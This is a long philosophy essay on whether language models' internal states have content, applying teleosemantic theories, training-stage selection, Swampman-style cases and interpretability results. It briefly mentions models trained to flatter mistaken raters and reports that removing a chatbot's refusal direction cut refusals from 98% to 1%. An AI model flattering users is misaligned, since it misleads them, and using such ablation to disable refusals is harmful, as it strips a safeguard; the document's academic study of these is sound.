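A defender of inheritance could reply that speakers are the producers of indicatives in Millikan's sense and hearers are the consumers, so whatever produces indicatives shares the function of producing true ones. This is plausible for people because hearers' responses shape how they speak. A child who calls a cow a dog gets corrected, and a speaker whom nobody believes any more has a reason to change. A printing press gets no such feedback, and neither does a model in pre-training, where no hearer forms a belief. In preference tuning, the rater is a kind of hearer and may reject false answers. But if those rejections give S a truth-directed function, the function comes from feedback rather than from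 human language.

### New names and designers' intentions

Copying also can't easily explain a name that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to invent a new name for a historical figure of its choice and give some facts about that person. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although the task required a name that no training text had used for him. In a harder version, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, then names and describes its parts. No earlier text could have referred to those parts, because they didn't exist.

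Lederman and Mahowald ask whether anyone's intentions could make the new name refer. The user may intend it to refer to whomever the model describes, but a random process could have generated the same prompt, and the name would seem to refer just as well. The reader's interpretation is too lenient a standard. If a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain, people could learn about the weather from it, but the frogs wouldn't be speaking English. Lederman and Mahowald think the problem would be easy to solve if models had beliefs and intentions, which some theories would attribute to them based on their present behaviour.

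Millikan's theory offers another answer, because it allows a new bee dance to get its content from an old mapping rule. "Let's call him X" is an established way of introducing a name, so a model that copies it may give a new name a referent through that convention. This works if the description that follows fits one person. If it fits nobody, because the model has mixed up two revolutionaries, then only some state inside the model could determine which of them the name refers to, and the convention doesn't explain how that state got its content.

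The makers' intentions are a more promising source, because they can cover cases the makers never thought of. A very precise thermometer can show a temperature nobody has considered, because its maker intended any number on the display to stand for the temperature. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's sentences meant anything.

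*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's chains of use in favor of designers' intentions. It argues that training uses texts only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might use philosophy books to count how often "and" occurs. On its account, a model's answers can still be true or false because its designers intended it to produce true and relevant answers. The essay calls producing such answers the model's proper function in Millikan's sense, and compares the model to a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F".

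Unlike chains of use, designers' intentions could give a model a function that concerns truth, but they do little to give S such a function. An engineer puts a sensor into a thermostat so that it will vary with the temperature, which gives the sensor a function of its own. The developers of a language model choose the data, the architecture and the training procedure, but they don't put S into the model, because S forms during training. If they wanted true answers but used a procedure that favoured likely ones, S may have survived because it produced likely ones. A false answer would then mean that the model had failed to do what its designers wanted, even if S had done exactly what training kept it for.

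### Whether meaning needs a speaker's intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models' sentences don't even have inherited meanings. Suppose Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what the object is and takes her to mean the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think what she said is false, which suggests her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend the argument to all words, since any string could belong to countless possible languages, and a speaker's intentions are needed to select one. These intentions can be implicit, but they hold that a system trained to predict tokens lacks even implicit ones. On their view, readers find meaning in its outputs by pretending that a competent speaker wrote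 them.

On Millikan's account, a word's history can determine which meaning it has, a role that Hattiangadi and Schoubye give to intentions. The two words spelled "bat" have separate lineages, and an output belongs to the lineage that explains why the model produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning is relevant. This is true of the vector that enters the network, but Grindrod explains that later layers adjust it according to the surrounding words. A model writing about caves can therefore produce "bat" because of how people use the word for the animal. Some outputs may remain ambiguous, but this doesn't make all of them meaningless.

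Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy has meaning, because the copier preserves the meaning of the original. They deny that models preserve meaning in this way. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and word statistics as English but very different meanings. Training a model on that community's texts would produce the same weights and outputs as training it on English, so they conclude that the model responds only to statistics. However, a photocopier would also produce identical pages in both communities, and its copies would still mean different things. An output can therefore have meaning even if the system that produced it is insensitive to meaning. The imagined community is better evidence that inherited meaning doesn't affect which internal states training keeps.

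Baggio and Murphy hold that people refer to things and words don't. They point out that a reader would have the same marks to interpret in Luke's message and in an ant's trail of the same shape. The difference, they say, is that the reader suspects Luke meant something. But they recognise that if "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano refers to nobody, it is hard to say which parts of the biography are false. They therefore suggest that a model's text can be *about* Peano or electrons even though the model can't refer to them. This gives defenders of inherited meaning much of what they want, since people could then check the text against the facts.

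This dispute matters less for S than for the model's outputs. If a sentence needs a speaker's intentions to have meaning, the model must have states with content before its sentences can mean anything, so those states can't get their content from the sentences. Otherwise, its sentences can have meaning whatever S represents.

### Accepting a report and predicting one

Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia read it or heard it from someone, so a model's reliance on text doesn't by itself prevent its states from having the function of being true. But an atlas gives its reader only information. Her belief gets its function from her own belief-forming mechanisms, and if the atlas is wrong, she may travel to the wrong city to see the parliament.

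One can also predict a report without accepting it. A lawyer may correctly expect a lying witness to say he was at home. A model's predictions in pre-training succeed in the same way, by matching what someone says.

Predicting many reports may nevertheless require something like accepting some of them. Suppose that Canberra and Sydney are the only candidates, that atlases name the right capital 95% of the time and that forum posts do so 60% of the time. A reader with no initial preference finds "Canberra" in an atlas and "Sydney" in a post. If the two sources make mistakes independently, the odds in favour of Canberra are

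(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.60) ≈ 12.7

which is a probability of 93%. A model that has to predict further reports can use the same figure. It should expect the next atlas to say "Canberra" with a probability of 88% and the next post to say it with a probability of 59%. A state that carried the 93% would combine reports according to their reliability, much as the reader's belief does, and later layers would adjust it for each source.

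The calculation holds only if the mistakes are independent. If all the atlases copied the same error, the reader could still discover it by going to Canberra, but a model in pre-training can only compare texts with other texts.

Some experimental evidence suggests that models learn to distinguish sources in this way. The small networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained became less confident in memorised facts after reading a false statement. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (2023), found a similar effect on what models learn. They fine-tuned models on definitions linking made-up names to famous people, together with questions and answers about those names. Each definition carried one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag agreed with the answers, while those with the other tag did not.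 The researchers then fine-tuned the models on new definitions without questions. When later asked about the new names, the models answered better if the definition carried the tag whose earlier definitions had agreed with the answers.

The models had therefore learned to make more use of text from a source that seemed reliable, which is closer to a reader's trust than to simple repetition. But in this experiment, a definition was "reliable" if it agreed with the other training text, whether or not that text was true.

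Feedback from outside the text could change this. If developers reward a model for accurate forecasts, training can strengthen its reliance on sources whose reports match what later happens. Relying on those sources could then have a function concerning the world, but that function would come from the outcomes of the model's forecasts, not from the reports it read.

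## Which training stage fixes content when several are stacked

A chatbot typically goes through pre-training, supervised fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on checked answers, in roughly that order. One stage may preserve a state because it matches text, and another may preserve the same state because it helps the model give true answers. Suppose pre-training builds S, every later stage leaves S unchanged, and the text-only view is right about pre-training, so that S starts with only text content. It is then unclear whether S represents a likely word or Australia's capital in the finished chatbot.

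One view, which we can call the origin view, is that the stage that first built a state fixes its content, so S still has text content. The recency view is that the most recent stage that maintained the state fixes its content, so S represents the capital if feedback on accuracy maintained S. The layered view is that every stage that selected the state gives it a function, so S can have both contents.

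The origin view has some initial appeal because pre-training explains why S exists and has the form it does, whereas later training that didn't change S seems to explain nothing about it.

### Feathers and the appendix

Philosophers of biology have had a similar dispute about traits. Some biologists think that feathers first spread because they kept animals warm, and that they helped animals fly only later. *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz 1999) gives further examples from Peter Godfrey-Smith, such as bones, which may have begun as a way of storing phosphates. If the earliest selection fixed a trait's function, biologists could be badly wrong about what bones are for. Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed a modern-history view, on which a trait's function is the effect that selection has recently favoured it for. Recent selection usually maintains a trait that is already common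 rather than spreading a new one.

Vestigial organs are the usual test case. Our distant ancestors' appendix housed bacteria that broke down cellulose, which humans no longer need to digest. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, call the appendix a relic of previous selection. Schwartz credits Griffiths's *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* with pointing out that such organs still have their old functions on any theory that counts selection at any time in the past. Biologists regard them as having lost those functions, and the modern-history view implies the same.

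A network could have vestiges too. Suppose pre-training built a state that predicts the copyright notice at the end of a web article, and the chatbot never has any use for that state. On the origin view, the state still represents that a copyright notice is coming, while on the recency view it eventually loses this function and represents nothing.

How soon this happens depends on what counts as recent. For Griffiths, the recent period is long enough for a useless trait to start degenerating, given the mutation rate and population size. In a network, useless weights degenerate only if weight decay shrinks them or updates made for other purposes disturb them. A short post-training stage may do little of either, and then pre-training still counts as recent when the stage ends.

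The comparison with organs is also less convincing for content than for function in general. Someone who learned at school that Canberra is the capital and never thought about it again still has a belief about Australia. A defender of the recency view can reply that the person's memory as a whole has stayed in use. Godfrey-Smith's definition applies to families of items, so the recent success of some members can give a function to others. Similarly, if the same weights map every country to its capital, questions about France and Poland could help maintain the function of S even if no question was about Australia.

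Feathers still keep birds warm, which fits the layered view. A feather can have two functions without difficulty, but two contents can conflict. If Australia's capital moves unnoticed, S is correct about the likely word and incorrect about the capital. A defender of layering could say that S has content about text for later network layers that continue quotations and content about the world for those that answer questions, but would need evidence that the network is divided this way. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components of an AI system might acquire content through different histories, which is easier to accept than one state having two contents.

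### Why a state survives later training

The argument that feedback on accuracy gives internal states functions concerning the world depends on why those states survive training. Such a state could survive for at least three reasons.

S may survive because it earns reward. Updates for other tasks, such as writing poems, can disturb the weights that produce S. If the model then starts to answer "Sydney" and loses reward, further updates strengthen "Canberra" again. S looks much the same at the end of the stage as at the beginning because feedback repaired it. This resembles the selection that keeps a useful organ from degenerating.

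S may also survive because it receives no gradient, so no update acts on the weights that produce it or carry its influence. This happens if the stage consists entirely of problems that don't use S, such as geometry problems. It can also happen if S always succeeds. GRPO, for example, updates the network using only the differences between each attempt's reward and the group's average. If all eight attempts at a question answer "Canberra", their rewards are equal and provide no gradient.

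The same problem arises in biology. Schwartz points out that natural selection acts only where individuals differ in heritable ways that affect their fitness, and that a useful trait may not have varied recently. Selection can itself reduce this variation by favouring genetic arrangements that protect an important trait from mutations. In one study of fruit flies, the traits that mattered more to fitness varied less. Godfrey-Smith accepted that if traits persist mainly through "various kinds of inertia", many claims about modern-history functions are false. If his definition is applied to a network, S could, oddly, lose its chance of a truth-directed function by being too reliable.

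Finally, a penalty for departing from the earlier model may protect S, as in the idealised preference tuning that Shapira and colleagues analysed. Suppose the model initially answers "Canberra" 95% of the time, but the raters think the capital is Sydney and give "Sydney" a reward 1 point higher. If *k*, the weight of reward relative to staying close to the earlier model, is 1, the odds on "Canberra" fall from 19:1 to about 7:1, so the model still gives that answer 87% of the time. S keeps most of its influence even though the raters preferred "Sydney" in every comparison.

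The penalty protects falsehoods just as much. If the model had started with "Sydney" at 95% and the raters had preferred "Canberra", it would still answer "Sydney" 87% of the time. So if S survives because of the penalty, that is no evidence that training kept S for being true.

Even when reward maintains a state, it may do so because of a different effect from the one being considered. Schwartz imagines feathers that are worse for flight and also let chicks die of cold before they can fly. Selection removes these feathers because they fail to keep the chicks warm, so flight plays no part in maintaining the better ones. The mouse gene Syk is a real example. Biologists were studying its role in the immune system, but most mice without it died before or just after birth, apparently because their blood vessels had not developed properly. Similarly, the weights behind S might also help the model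 to spell "Canberra", and training might maintain them for that reason.

### A counterfactual test

One way to separate these cases is to ask whether later training would have changed S if S had not tracked the truth. Griffiths's definition of function has a similar clause, which allows a trait to have a function if selection would have acted on it recently had mutation not been unusually rare. Godfrey-Smith instead requires selection to have actually occurred.

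To apply the test, we imagine replacing S with a state that favours "Sydney" and then running the same post-training. The table compares the results with those of a definition that requires actual selection.

| Why S survived | Did this stage actually select S for truth? | Would it have weakened a state favouring "Sydney"? |
|---|---|---|
| Updates for other tasks damaged S, and accurate feedback restored it | yes | yes |
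| All attempts relied on S and passed an accurate check | no | yes, if some attempts would then have said "Canberra" |
| No task made any use of S | no | no |
| Raters preferred "Sydney", and the penalty protected S | no | no |

The condition in the second row matters. If the altered model answered "Sydney" 95% of the time, a group of eight attempts would include at least one "Canberra" about 34% of the time, and training on those groups would weaken the false state. If the model never answered "Canberra", every attempt would get a reward of 0, and a program that compares rewards only within a group would leave the false state unchanged.

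A strict defender of selected functions will object that a function depends on what happened, not on what would have happened. If no thief ever came, a guard who would have stopped one doesn't explain why a painting is still in the museum. This is a good reason to deny S a new function when post-training never used it. But when S contributed to eight answers and the program checked all of them, S was actually exposed to feedback that could have weakened it. The most defensible version of the test therefore requires both that the stage assessed outputs S influenced and that it would have weakened S if those outputs had been false. The test must also include questions the raters get wrong, since otherwise a state that tracks the raters' opinions would pass too.

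The test should examine a state's influence as well as the state itself. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions a finding by Lee and colleagues that preference tuning made a model less toxic without removing the vectors that promoted toxic text. The model instead learned adjustments that bypassed them. Post-training could likewise leave a false state about Australia intact but prevent it from affecting the answer.

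Schwartz proposes another solution, the Continuing Usefulness account. For a trait to have a function, the account requires that selection once favoured the trait for some effect, perhaps long ago, and that the same effect has recently helped the trait's bearers survive and reproduce. This handles traits that have stopped varying, but it doesn't help S acquire a new function. If pre-training selected S only for matching text, the usefulness of tracking the capital in post-training isn't enough, because S must also have been selected for it. If pre-training already selected S for tracking the capital, continued success is enough to preserve that function. The account therefore gives S a truth-directed function only if post-training selects S for tracking the capital or the argument from pre-training already succeeds.

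### Internal states before and after post-training

Du and colleagues compared pre-trained models, mainly from the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families, with versions that had also gone through supervised fine-tuning or full post-training. The results suggest that post-training leaves some kinds of internal states largely unchanged and replaces others.

To locate factual knowledge, they gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether it was true. They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France". If this moved the answer towards "TRUE", the activation carried relevant information. In the Llama family, the maps of these effects for the pre-trained and fully post-trained models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

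They also moved activations between models. Activations from the pre-trained model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. Post-training therefore kept the old encodings usable while developing new ones. On the origin view, a chatbot could contain two states about the same fact, an old one with text content and a new one with world content.

Du and colleagues found a "truthfulness direction" by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The directions from before and after post-training were very similar. A probe based on the pre-trained Llama model's direction classified statements from the fully post-trained model's activations about as well as that model's own probe did. The differences were less than 4 percentage points on six sets of statements. Adding or subtracting the pre-trained model's direction also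 shifted the post-trained model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as using its own.

Refusal was different. The fully post-trained Llama model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from the activations reduced the rate to 1%, but removing the pre-trained model's direction left it at 95%. Post-training seems to have largely built the mechanism the chatbot uses to refuse, so even on the origin view, that mechanism gets a function from post-training.

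On the origin view, pre-training fixes the content of the truthfulness direction, whatever that content is. On the recency view, post-training could have given the direction a truth-directed function, but only if feedback on accuracy maintained it. On the layered view, it could have that function as well as an earlier one about text. We can't tell which view is right from the similarity of the directions before and after post-training. We can't even tell whether feedback on accuracy maintained the direction, because reward, a lack of updates and a penalty for change can all preserve one.

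The direction may not be about truth. Du and colleagues measured it at the end of the prompt, just before the model wrote "TRUE" or "FALSE", so it might partly encode which of those words comes next. The statements were also simple and unambiguous, so a state that tracked common opinion would have given nearly the same results.

A related dispute concerns whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or draws out ones the model already has. An answer the model never produces can't earn a reward, which suggests that training draws out existing abilities. But training can also make a combination of existing steps reliable for the first time. Suppose a proof needs four particular steps and the model takes each with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. It finds the whole proof about once in 10,000 attempts. If training raises each probability to 90%, it finds the proof about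 66% of the time.

If training only makes existing states more likely to operate, then on the origin view the states behind the proof keep their old contents. On the recency view, the proof checker can give them functions concerning validity, and on the layered view they have those functions in addition to their old ones. If training builds a new state to coordinate the steps, that state gets its function from the checker on all three views. So evidence that reinforcement learning creates few new states would matter most for the origin view.

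### Whether a marginal stage can make the difference

Grindrod objects that it would be odd if "a relatively marginal procedure" such as fine-tuning determined whether a model has content. Language models impress us mainly because of pre-training. GPT-3 already produced impressive text before developers fine-tuned it as a chatbot, and it did better on a range of language tasks than earlier models that had been fine-tuned. These models' performance makes us wonder whether they have content, so it would be strange for the answer to depend on something that contributes little to that performance. Grindrod doesn't claim that a system needs to perform well to have content.

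Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this conflates how capable a system is with whether its internal states have content. Many simple animals have internal states with content, while a complex system might produce impressive outputs without having any such states. Fine-tuning could therefore add little to a model's abilities and still introduce a standard of success that depends on the world. In their later post, they also observe that models' abilities increasingly depend on fine-tuning, which weakens the premise that it is marginal.

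The reply succeeds against the objection as Grindrod states it, because a function depends on why an item is there, not on how impressive the system is. But the case of S suggests a harder version, in which fine-tuning left S exactly as it was and so may seem to have contributed nothing that could change what S represents, however important it was to the rest of the model. Answering this version requires evidence that accurate feedback maintained S, and calling the fine-tuning "feedback on accuracy" doesn't provide it.

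There may also be no exact moment when S acquires a new function. A single comparison between "Canberra" and "Sydney" seems too little to change S's function, while thousands of comparisons across many capitals seem enough. Similarly, when feathers evolved, there was presumably no first generation in which they were for flight. This vagueness doesn't count against the recency view in particular, because pre-training also builds S over many updates.

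### Identical weights and different histories

In Coelho Mollo and Millière's Lucky Pre-Training case, a purely pre-trained model happens to have the same weights as a preference-tuned model but lacks the world content that tuning gave the second model. A copy of the tuned model's file would be different, because its weights would come from the original's and it would therefore share the original's history.

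The three views' implications for the lucky model depend on whether preference tuning built the tuned model's states or only maintained them. If it built them, all three views are compatible with a difference between the two models. If it only maintained them, as we are supposing with S, then on the origin view S has the same text content in both models. On the recency view, S represents the capital in the tuned model and a likely word in the lucky one, provided that accurate feedback maintained S during tuning. On the layered view, S has both contents in the tuned model and only text content in the lucky one.

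A partial version of this case can arise without luck. A developer who releases both a pre-trained model and the chatbot made from it may release two copies of S produced by the same weights, only one of which has been through preference tuning. Du and colleagues' experiments go further by moving activations between networks with different training histories. When the post-trained model uses a pre-trained model's activation to judge where Paris is, the producer has been trained only to predict text, while the consumers may also have been selected for accurate answers. On Millikan's theory, the content also depends on whether the producer and consumers evolved or learned to work together. Here they share only their pre-training, so the transplanted activation may lack a function concerning the world even if the chatbot's own states and later layers have one.

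## Theories of function that do not depend on training history

If content depends on selection history, two systems can be exactly alike and still differ in what their states represent. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an extreme case in which a bolt of lightning hits a swamp and, by pure chance, leaves behind an exact physical copy of a living person. This Swampman walks and talks like the original, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On most teleosemantic theories, his heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood, and his brain states, at least at first, represent nothing.

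Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a counterpart for networks, which they call Swamp LLM. A developer trains one model in the usual way. A second model, Swamp LLM, gets random starting weights that happen to equal the first model's finished weights. It contains the state S and answers "Canberra" as reliably as the trained model, although it has never received any text or feedback.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that nothing inside Swamp LLM represents anything. Its states have no causal connection with the world, because neither Australia nor anything written about it helped to produce them. They also have no functions, so no objective standard makes "Canberra" a success and "Sydney" a failure. Even brief fine-tuning would begin to change this. Landau and Keren report that Shea takes a similar view of Swampman, who would acquire content by learning from feedback. But fine-tuning, like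 any later training, would presumably give S content only if it assessed answers that S influenced.

### Complaints about history

The verdict is especially awkward for interpretability research, which studies how networks work internally. Every experiment that alters activations would give the same results on both models. Someone who received the two files without labels could describe every step from "Australia" to "Canberra" and still not know which file contained representations.

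*The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark 2023) collects similar complaints from the literature on minds. Some critics object that content would be unknowable if it depended on history, because nobody has a record of the relevant past. For language models the record may exist, but a researcher who downloads a model often can't see its training data. Other critics object that a historical property can't cause anything. S pushes the output towards "Canberra" equally strongly in both models, so having content seems to make no difference to what it does. A participant in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, an online discussion among AI safety researchers, argues more simply that a swamp heart still pumps, and that denying it a function misses the reason for caring about functions.

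Another contributor to the same dialogue doubts that AI safety needs a theory that covers such improbable cases. Defenders of historical theories can also say that intuitions about Swampman are weak evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemanticists usually aim to describe the real nature of content, and people can recognise thoughts without being experts on their nature, just as they can recognise water without knowing chemistry.

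Swamp LLM is improbable, but less extreme cases that raise the same question could plausibly occur. In one such case, an engineer works out on paper which few weights to change so that a model answers "Canberra", and the result matches what training would have produced. No training favoured the new state, but later layers use it as they would use S.

A theory of function that does not appeal to history must still distinguish an item's function from its other effects and allow an item to have a function that it fails to perform. Historical theories do both by appealing to selection. For example, hearts were selected for pumping blood and not for the thumping sound they make, so pumping is the function even of a heart that cannot pump.

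### Propensities to survive

Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, propose that a trait has a function when it gives its owner a propensity that makes survival more likely in the owner's natural habitat. They argue that having a function can't consist in producing an effect, because most bees never use their stings, yet the stings have a function. Their account allows for this because a propensity can exist without being exercised, just as a glass can be fragile and never break.

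Bigelow and Pargetter argue that historical theories make functions depend too much on contingent facts. If the theory of natural selection turned out to be false, those theories would imply that hearts had never had the function of pumping blood, which William Harvey described more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. They also want to say that a trait evolved *because* it had a certain function. This is a real explanation on their theory, because the propensity came first, but it is close to empty on a historical theory, where having the function just is having evolved for that effect.

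Sandra Mitchell replies in *Function, fitness and disposition* (1995) that the propensity theory doesn't address the explanatory problem that led philosophers to develop historical theories. A trait's propensity explains why the trait is there only if the trait had the same propensity in the past and spread because of it. Peter McLaughlin raised another objection, which Mossio, Saborido and Moreno report in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009). He argued that for any effect of a trait, one can imagine circumstances in which it would help the trait's owner survive, so on the propensity theory every trait has an indefinite list of functions.

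A language model isn't alive, so applying the theory to S requires a substitute for survival. The obvious one is staying in service, since developers withdraw models that customers stop using. S would then have whatever function makes the model more likely to stay in service, which may not be matching the capital. Suppose customers are mistaken about 10 of every 100 questions they ask, and accept a correction only if they check it. If they check two of the ten, a model that tracks the truth satisfies them 92 times, compared with 98 for one that tracks their opinions. Tracking the truth does better only if they check more than five of the ten. The propensity theory gives Swamp LLM functions as soon as it has customers, but the dispute between world content and judgement content then arises again, with customers in place of raters.

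### Contributions to goals

In *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini define a function as a stable causal contribution to an organism's objective goals. The main goals are survival and inclusive fitness (reproductive success, including that of relatives), though organisms may have others. The definition covers artefacts as well as traits, so a hammer and a hand can both have functions by helping people reach their goals.

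Earlier goal theories had trouble explaining malfunction, because a heart that has stopped contributes nothing to any goal. *Rethinking Biological Functions* explains that Maley and Piccinini instead consider what a *type* of trait regularly contributes. A stopped heart belongs to a type whose members regularly keep their owners alive, so it still has that function even though it fails to perform it.

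In *Teleological Functions*, Piccinini describes a further problem, which he credits to Elselijn Kingma. A stomach full of food may stop digesting because its owner is running hard or because poison has paralysed it. The stomach contributes the same amount to its owner's goals in both cases, but it malfunctions only when poisoned. Piccinini answers that organs share limited resources. The runner's blood goes to the muscles, which need it more urgently, but no other organ benefits when poison stops the stomach.

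The same distinction is useful for a network. When a model writes the words of a tourist who is sure that the capital is Sydney, other states may override S, because the model can write only one word and the story needs "Sydney". But if S has no influence because of an error in compressing the model's weights, no other task benefits, and S is malfunctioning.

On this theory, the goals that matter for S are those of the model's users. If travellers regularly find the right city with the model's help, S contributes to their goals by matching the capital, which gives it a world-involving function that does not depend on training. If most users wanted material for quizzes that rewarded popular mistakes, S would contribute in another way. Swamp LLM could have the same functions once people relied on it, and perhaps earlier, if its states already count as the same type as the trained model's. Maley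 and Piccinini's theory is about functions rather than content, so a teleosemanticist who adopts it would still need a rule for deriving content from functions.

### Functions defined by what would help

Bence Nanay thinks that most theories of function go wrong by relying on types of trait. On a historical theory, my heart is for pumping because earlier hearts pumped. But the most plausible way to identify hearts is by their function of pumping, which makes the definition circular. In *A Modal Theory of Function*, he therefore proposes that, roughly, an individual trait has the function of doing F if its doing F *would* contribute to its owner's fitness.

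*Teleosemantics without Etiology* (Nanay 2014) explains a trait's function by what would help the organism in possible situations similar to the actual one. A stopped heart has the function of pumping because pumping helps in the most similar situations where the heart pumps. If wiggling your ears killed approaching predators, that would help too, but killing predators isn't your ears' function, because a world where this happens is too unlike ours. Swampman's heart gets its function in the same way as anyone else's. Likewise, a state represents something if carrying information about it would contribute to the organism's fitness.

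Some accurate states lead to harm. If someone throws a hand grenade and you catch it, your brain has represented its position correctly, and you die as a result. Nanay answers that in similar situations the same information would have helped you duck.

The circularity that motivates Nanay's theory is less serious for a network. Selection in training acted on earlier stages of the same weights, so tracing the history of S doesn't require comparing it with other networks' states. A researcher still has to decide which early pattern of activity counts as an early version of S, but can do this without mentioning functions, by following the weights through saved copies.

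The modal theory does not cover S, because Nanay restricts it to states that directly guide action, such as those that represent a cup's position and weight when you reach for it. He excludes beliefs, and a state concerning Australia's capital is much more like a belief than like a state that guides a hand. One could extend the theory by replacing fitness with success at a task, so that S represents the capital if carrying information about the capital would help the model succeed. But something would then have to determine what the task is, and on the historical view training did that.

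In *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions*, Artiga argues that the property Nanay defines isn't the one scientists attribute when they say that a trait has a function. Part of the difficulty is that, for Nanay, how similar a possible situation must be depends on what we are trying to explain. Hundertmark notes that this fits badly with the aim of explaining minds by functions, because explanatory interests are themselves states of mind.

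### Hundertmark's dilemma

Hundertmark's main argument applies to any theory on which content depends on how the parts of a system would behave. He applies it to the theories of Nanay and Timothy Schroeder. Schroeder holds that functions come from regulation. On his theory, a brain state represents prey if the brain is disposed to correct the state whenever it fails to match the presence of prey.

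Whether a part of the brain would behave in the required way depends on the body and the surroundings, so if actual circumstances count, states lose their content too easily. A blindfold stops the brain from correcting its visual states, but a blindfolded person can still have visual hallucinations with content. An animal that has broken bones or can't breed may be unable to do anything that improves its fitness, but it still acts.

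The natural reply is that these states would behave as required under *standard* conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because cling film isn't part of the standard conditions for testing solubility. Hundertmark then asks what makes sight and healthy bones standard for an animal. The most plausible answer is that the animal was designed to work with them, and for organisms "designed" refers to past selection. The theory then depends on history again, and so faces the Swampman objection again.

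Both halves of the argument apply to language models. A chatbot that checks its answers by searching the web corrects some of its states in roughly the way Schroeder describes. If actual circumstances counted, those states would lose their content whenever the connection failed. If only standard conditions count, those could be the conditions of training, which would make the account depend on history again. But a network is an artefact, so the people who run it can decide what conditions it is meant to work in. Their present intentions can set the standard without reference to its training, an option Hundertmark doesn't need to consider for animals.

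### Contributions to a self-maintaining system

Mossio and colleagues try to explain both why a trait is present and what counts as success for it by the organisation it now belongs to. A heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the living body repairs and feeds the heart. Pumping blood therefore helps explain why the heart is still there, as on the historical theory, but the explanation appeals to how one animal works now. Mossio and colleagues hold that a trait has a function if it helps maintain an organisation that in turn produces the trait, a mutual dependence they call closure.

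They also require the system to have distinct parts that make different contributions. A candle flame maintains itself by melting and vaporising the wax it burns, but it has no such parts. The theory can easily account for Swampman, because pumping is his heart's function as soon as the heart supplies blood to the body that sustains it. Reproduction is harder to explain, because sperm don't help to maintain the animal that makes them.

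Mark Bickhard's account of representation rests on a similar idea. Some bacteria keep swimming while the concentration of sugar around them rises and tumble in a new direction when it falls. The state that keeps a bacterium swimming helps maintain the bacterium only if there is food ahead. If the bacterium is swimming toward saccharin, a sweetener that doesn't feed it, the state is in error. This standard of error depends on what the living bacterium needs, regardless of what its ancestors did.

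A language model on a server doesn't maintain itself in this way. Its weights don't wear out with use, and running the model doesn't repair them. If someone switches off the server, the weights stay unchanged on a disk, whereas an organism whose processes stop soon decays. If the system is the network alone, S has no function, because S doesn't help to maintain anything that maintains S.

A larger system might qualify, such as a firm that sells access to a model. Mossio and colleagues expect their theory to extend to artefacts but leave the details for later, so this is an extrapolation. The firm earns money from the model's answers and spends some of it on the servers that store and run the weights. S contributes to those answers, so it helps maintain the firm that maintains it. However, the firm survives on payment, and a false answer that sells as well as a true one maintains it equally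 well. S would therefore have the function of matching the capital only if wrong answers cost the firm money. Users are worse candidates because most of them don't maintain the weights, though someone who runs a model on her own computer and keeps it because it is useful comes closer.

A long-running AI agent could meet the conditions more directly. Suppose it sells its services for months and pays for the server that holds its own weights. If it overestimates its account balance, a payment fails and the server shuts down. Its states about the account therefore help to maintain the agent, and the agent maintains the weights that produce those states, whether the weights came from training or from a swamp. S would have a similar role if the agent arranged trips to Canberra for a living. But self-maintenance can depend on caution as well as accuracy. An agent that always slightly underestimated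 its balance might last longer than an accurate one, just as an animal may benefit from false alarms about predators.

### Deployment functions

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes a theory designed for AI systems. A system has a deployment function if people design it, deploy it or use it for some purpose. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. A component's function is whatever it does to contribute to the system's purpose. If S helps the chatbot to answer by carrying information about Australia's capital, then carrying that information is S's function, and S misrepresents when it fails to do so.

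An earlier paper by Hurshman argued that parts of a trained network can't get functions from people's intentions, because engineers don't know what those parts do. The new paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have known about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, so forming the plates was a function of the minerals. Bigelow and Pargetter had similarly observed that toolmakers may copy the shape of a good hammer for generations without realising that the shape balances it.

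The paper's main argument for preferring deployment functions is that they fit the aims of interpretability research. Researchers usually attribute contents to a model's states to predict its failures and make it more useful. Those aims concern what people now use the model for, which may differ from what training favoured. The paper also argues that deployment functions, unlike mere causal roles, allow for malfunction, because the system as a whole is *supposed* to do something.

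Training history is often good evidence about future failures. If raters rewarded flattery, a researcher can expect the model to go wrong when a user is mistaken. A defender of deployment functions can accept this and say that the history helps us discover how S responds to new cases but doesn't determine what S represents.

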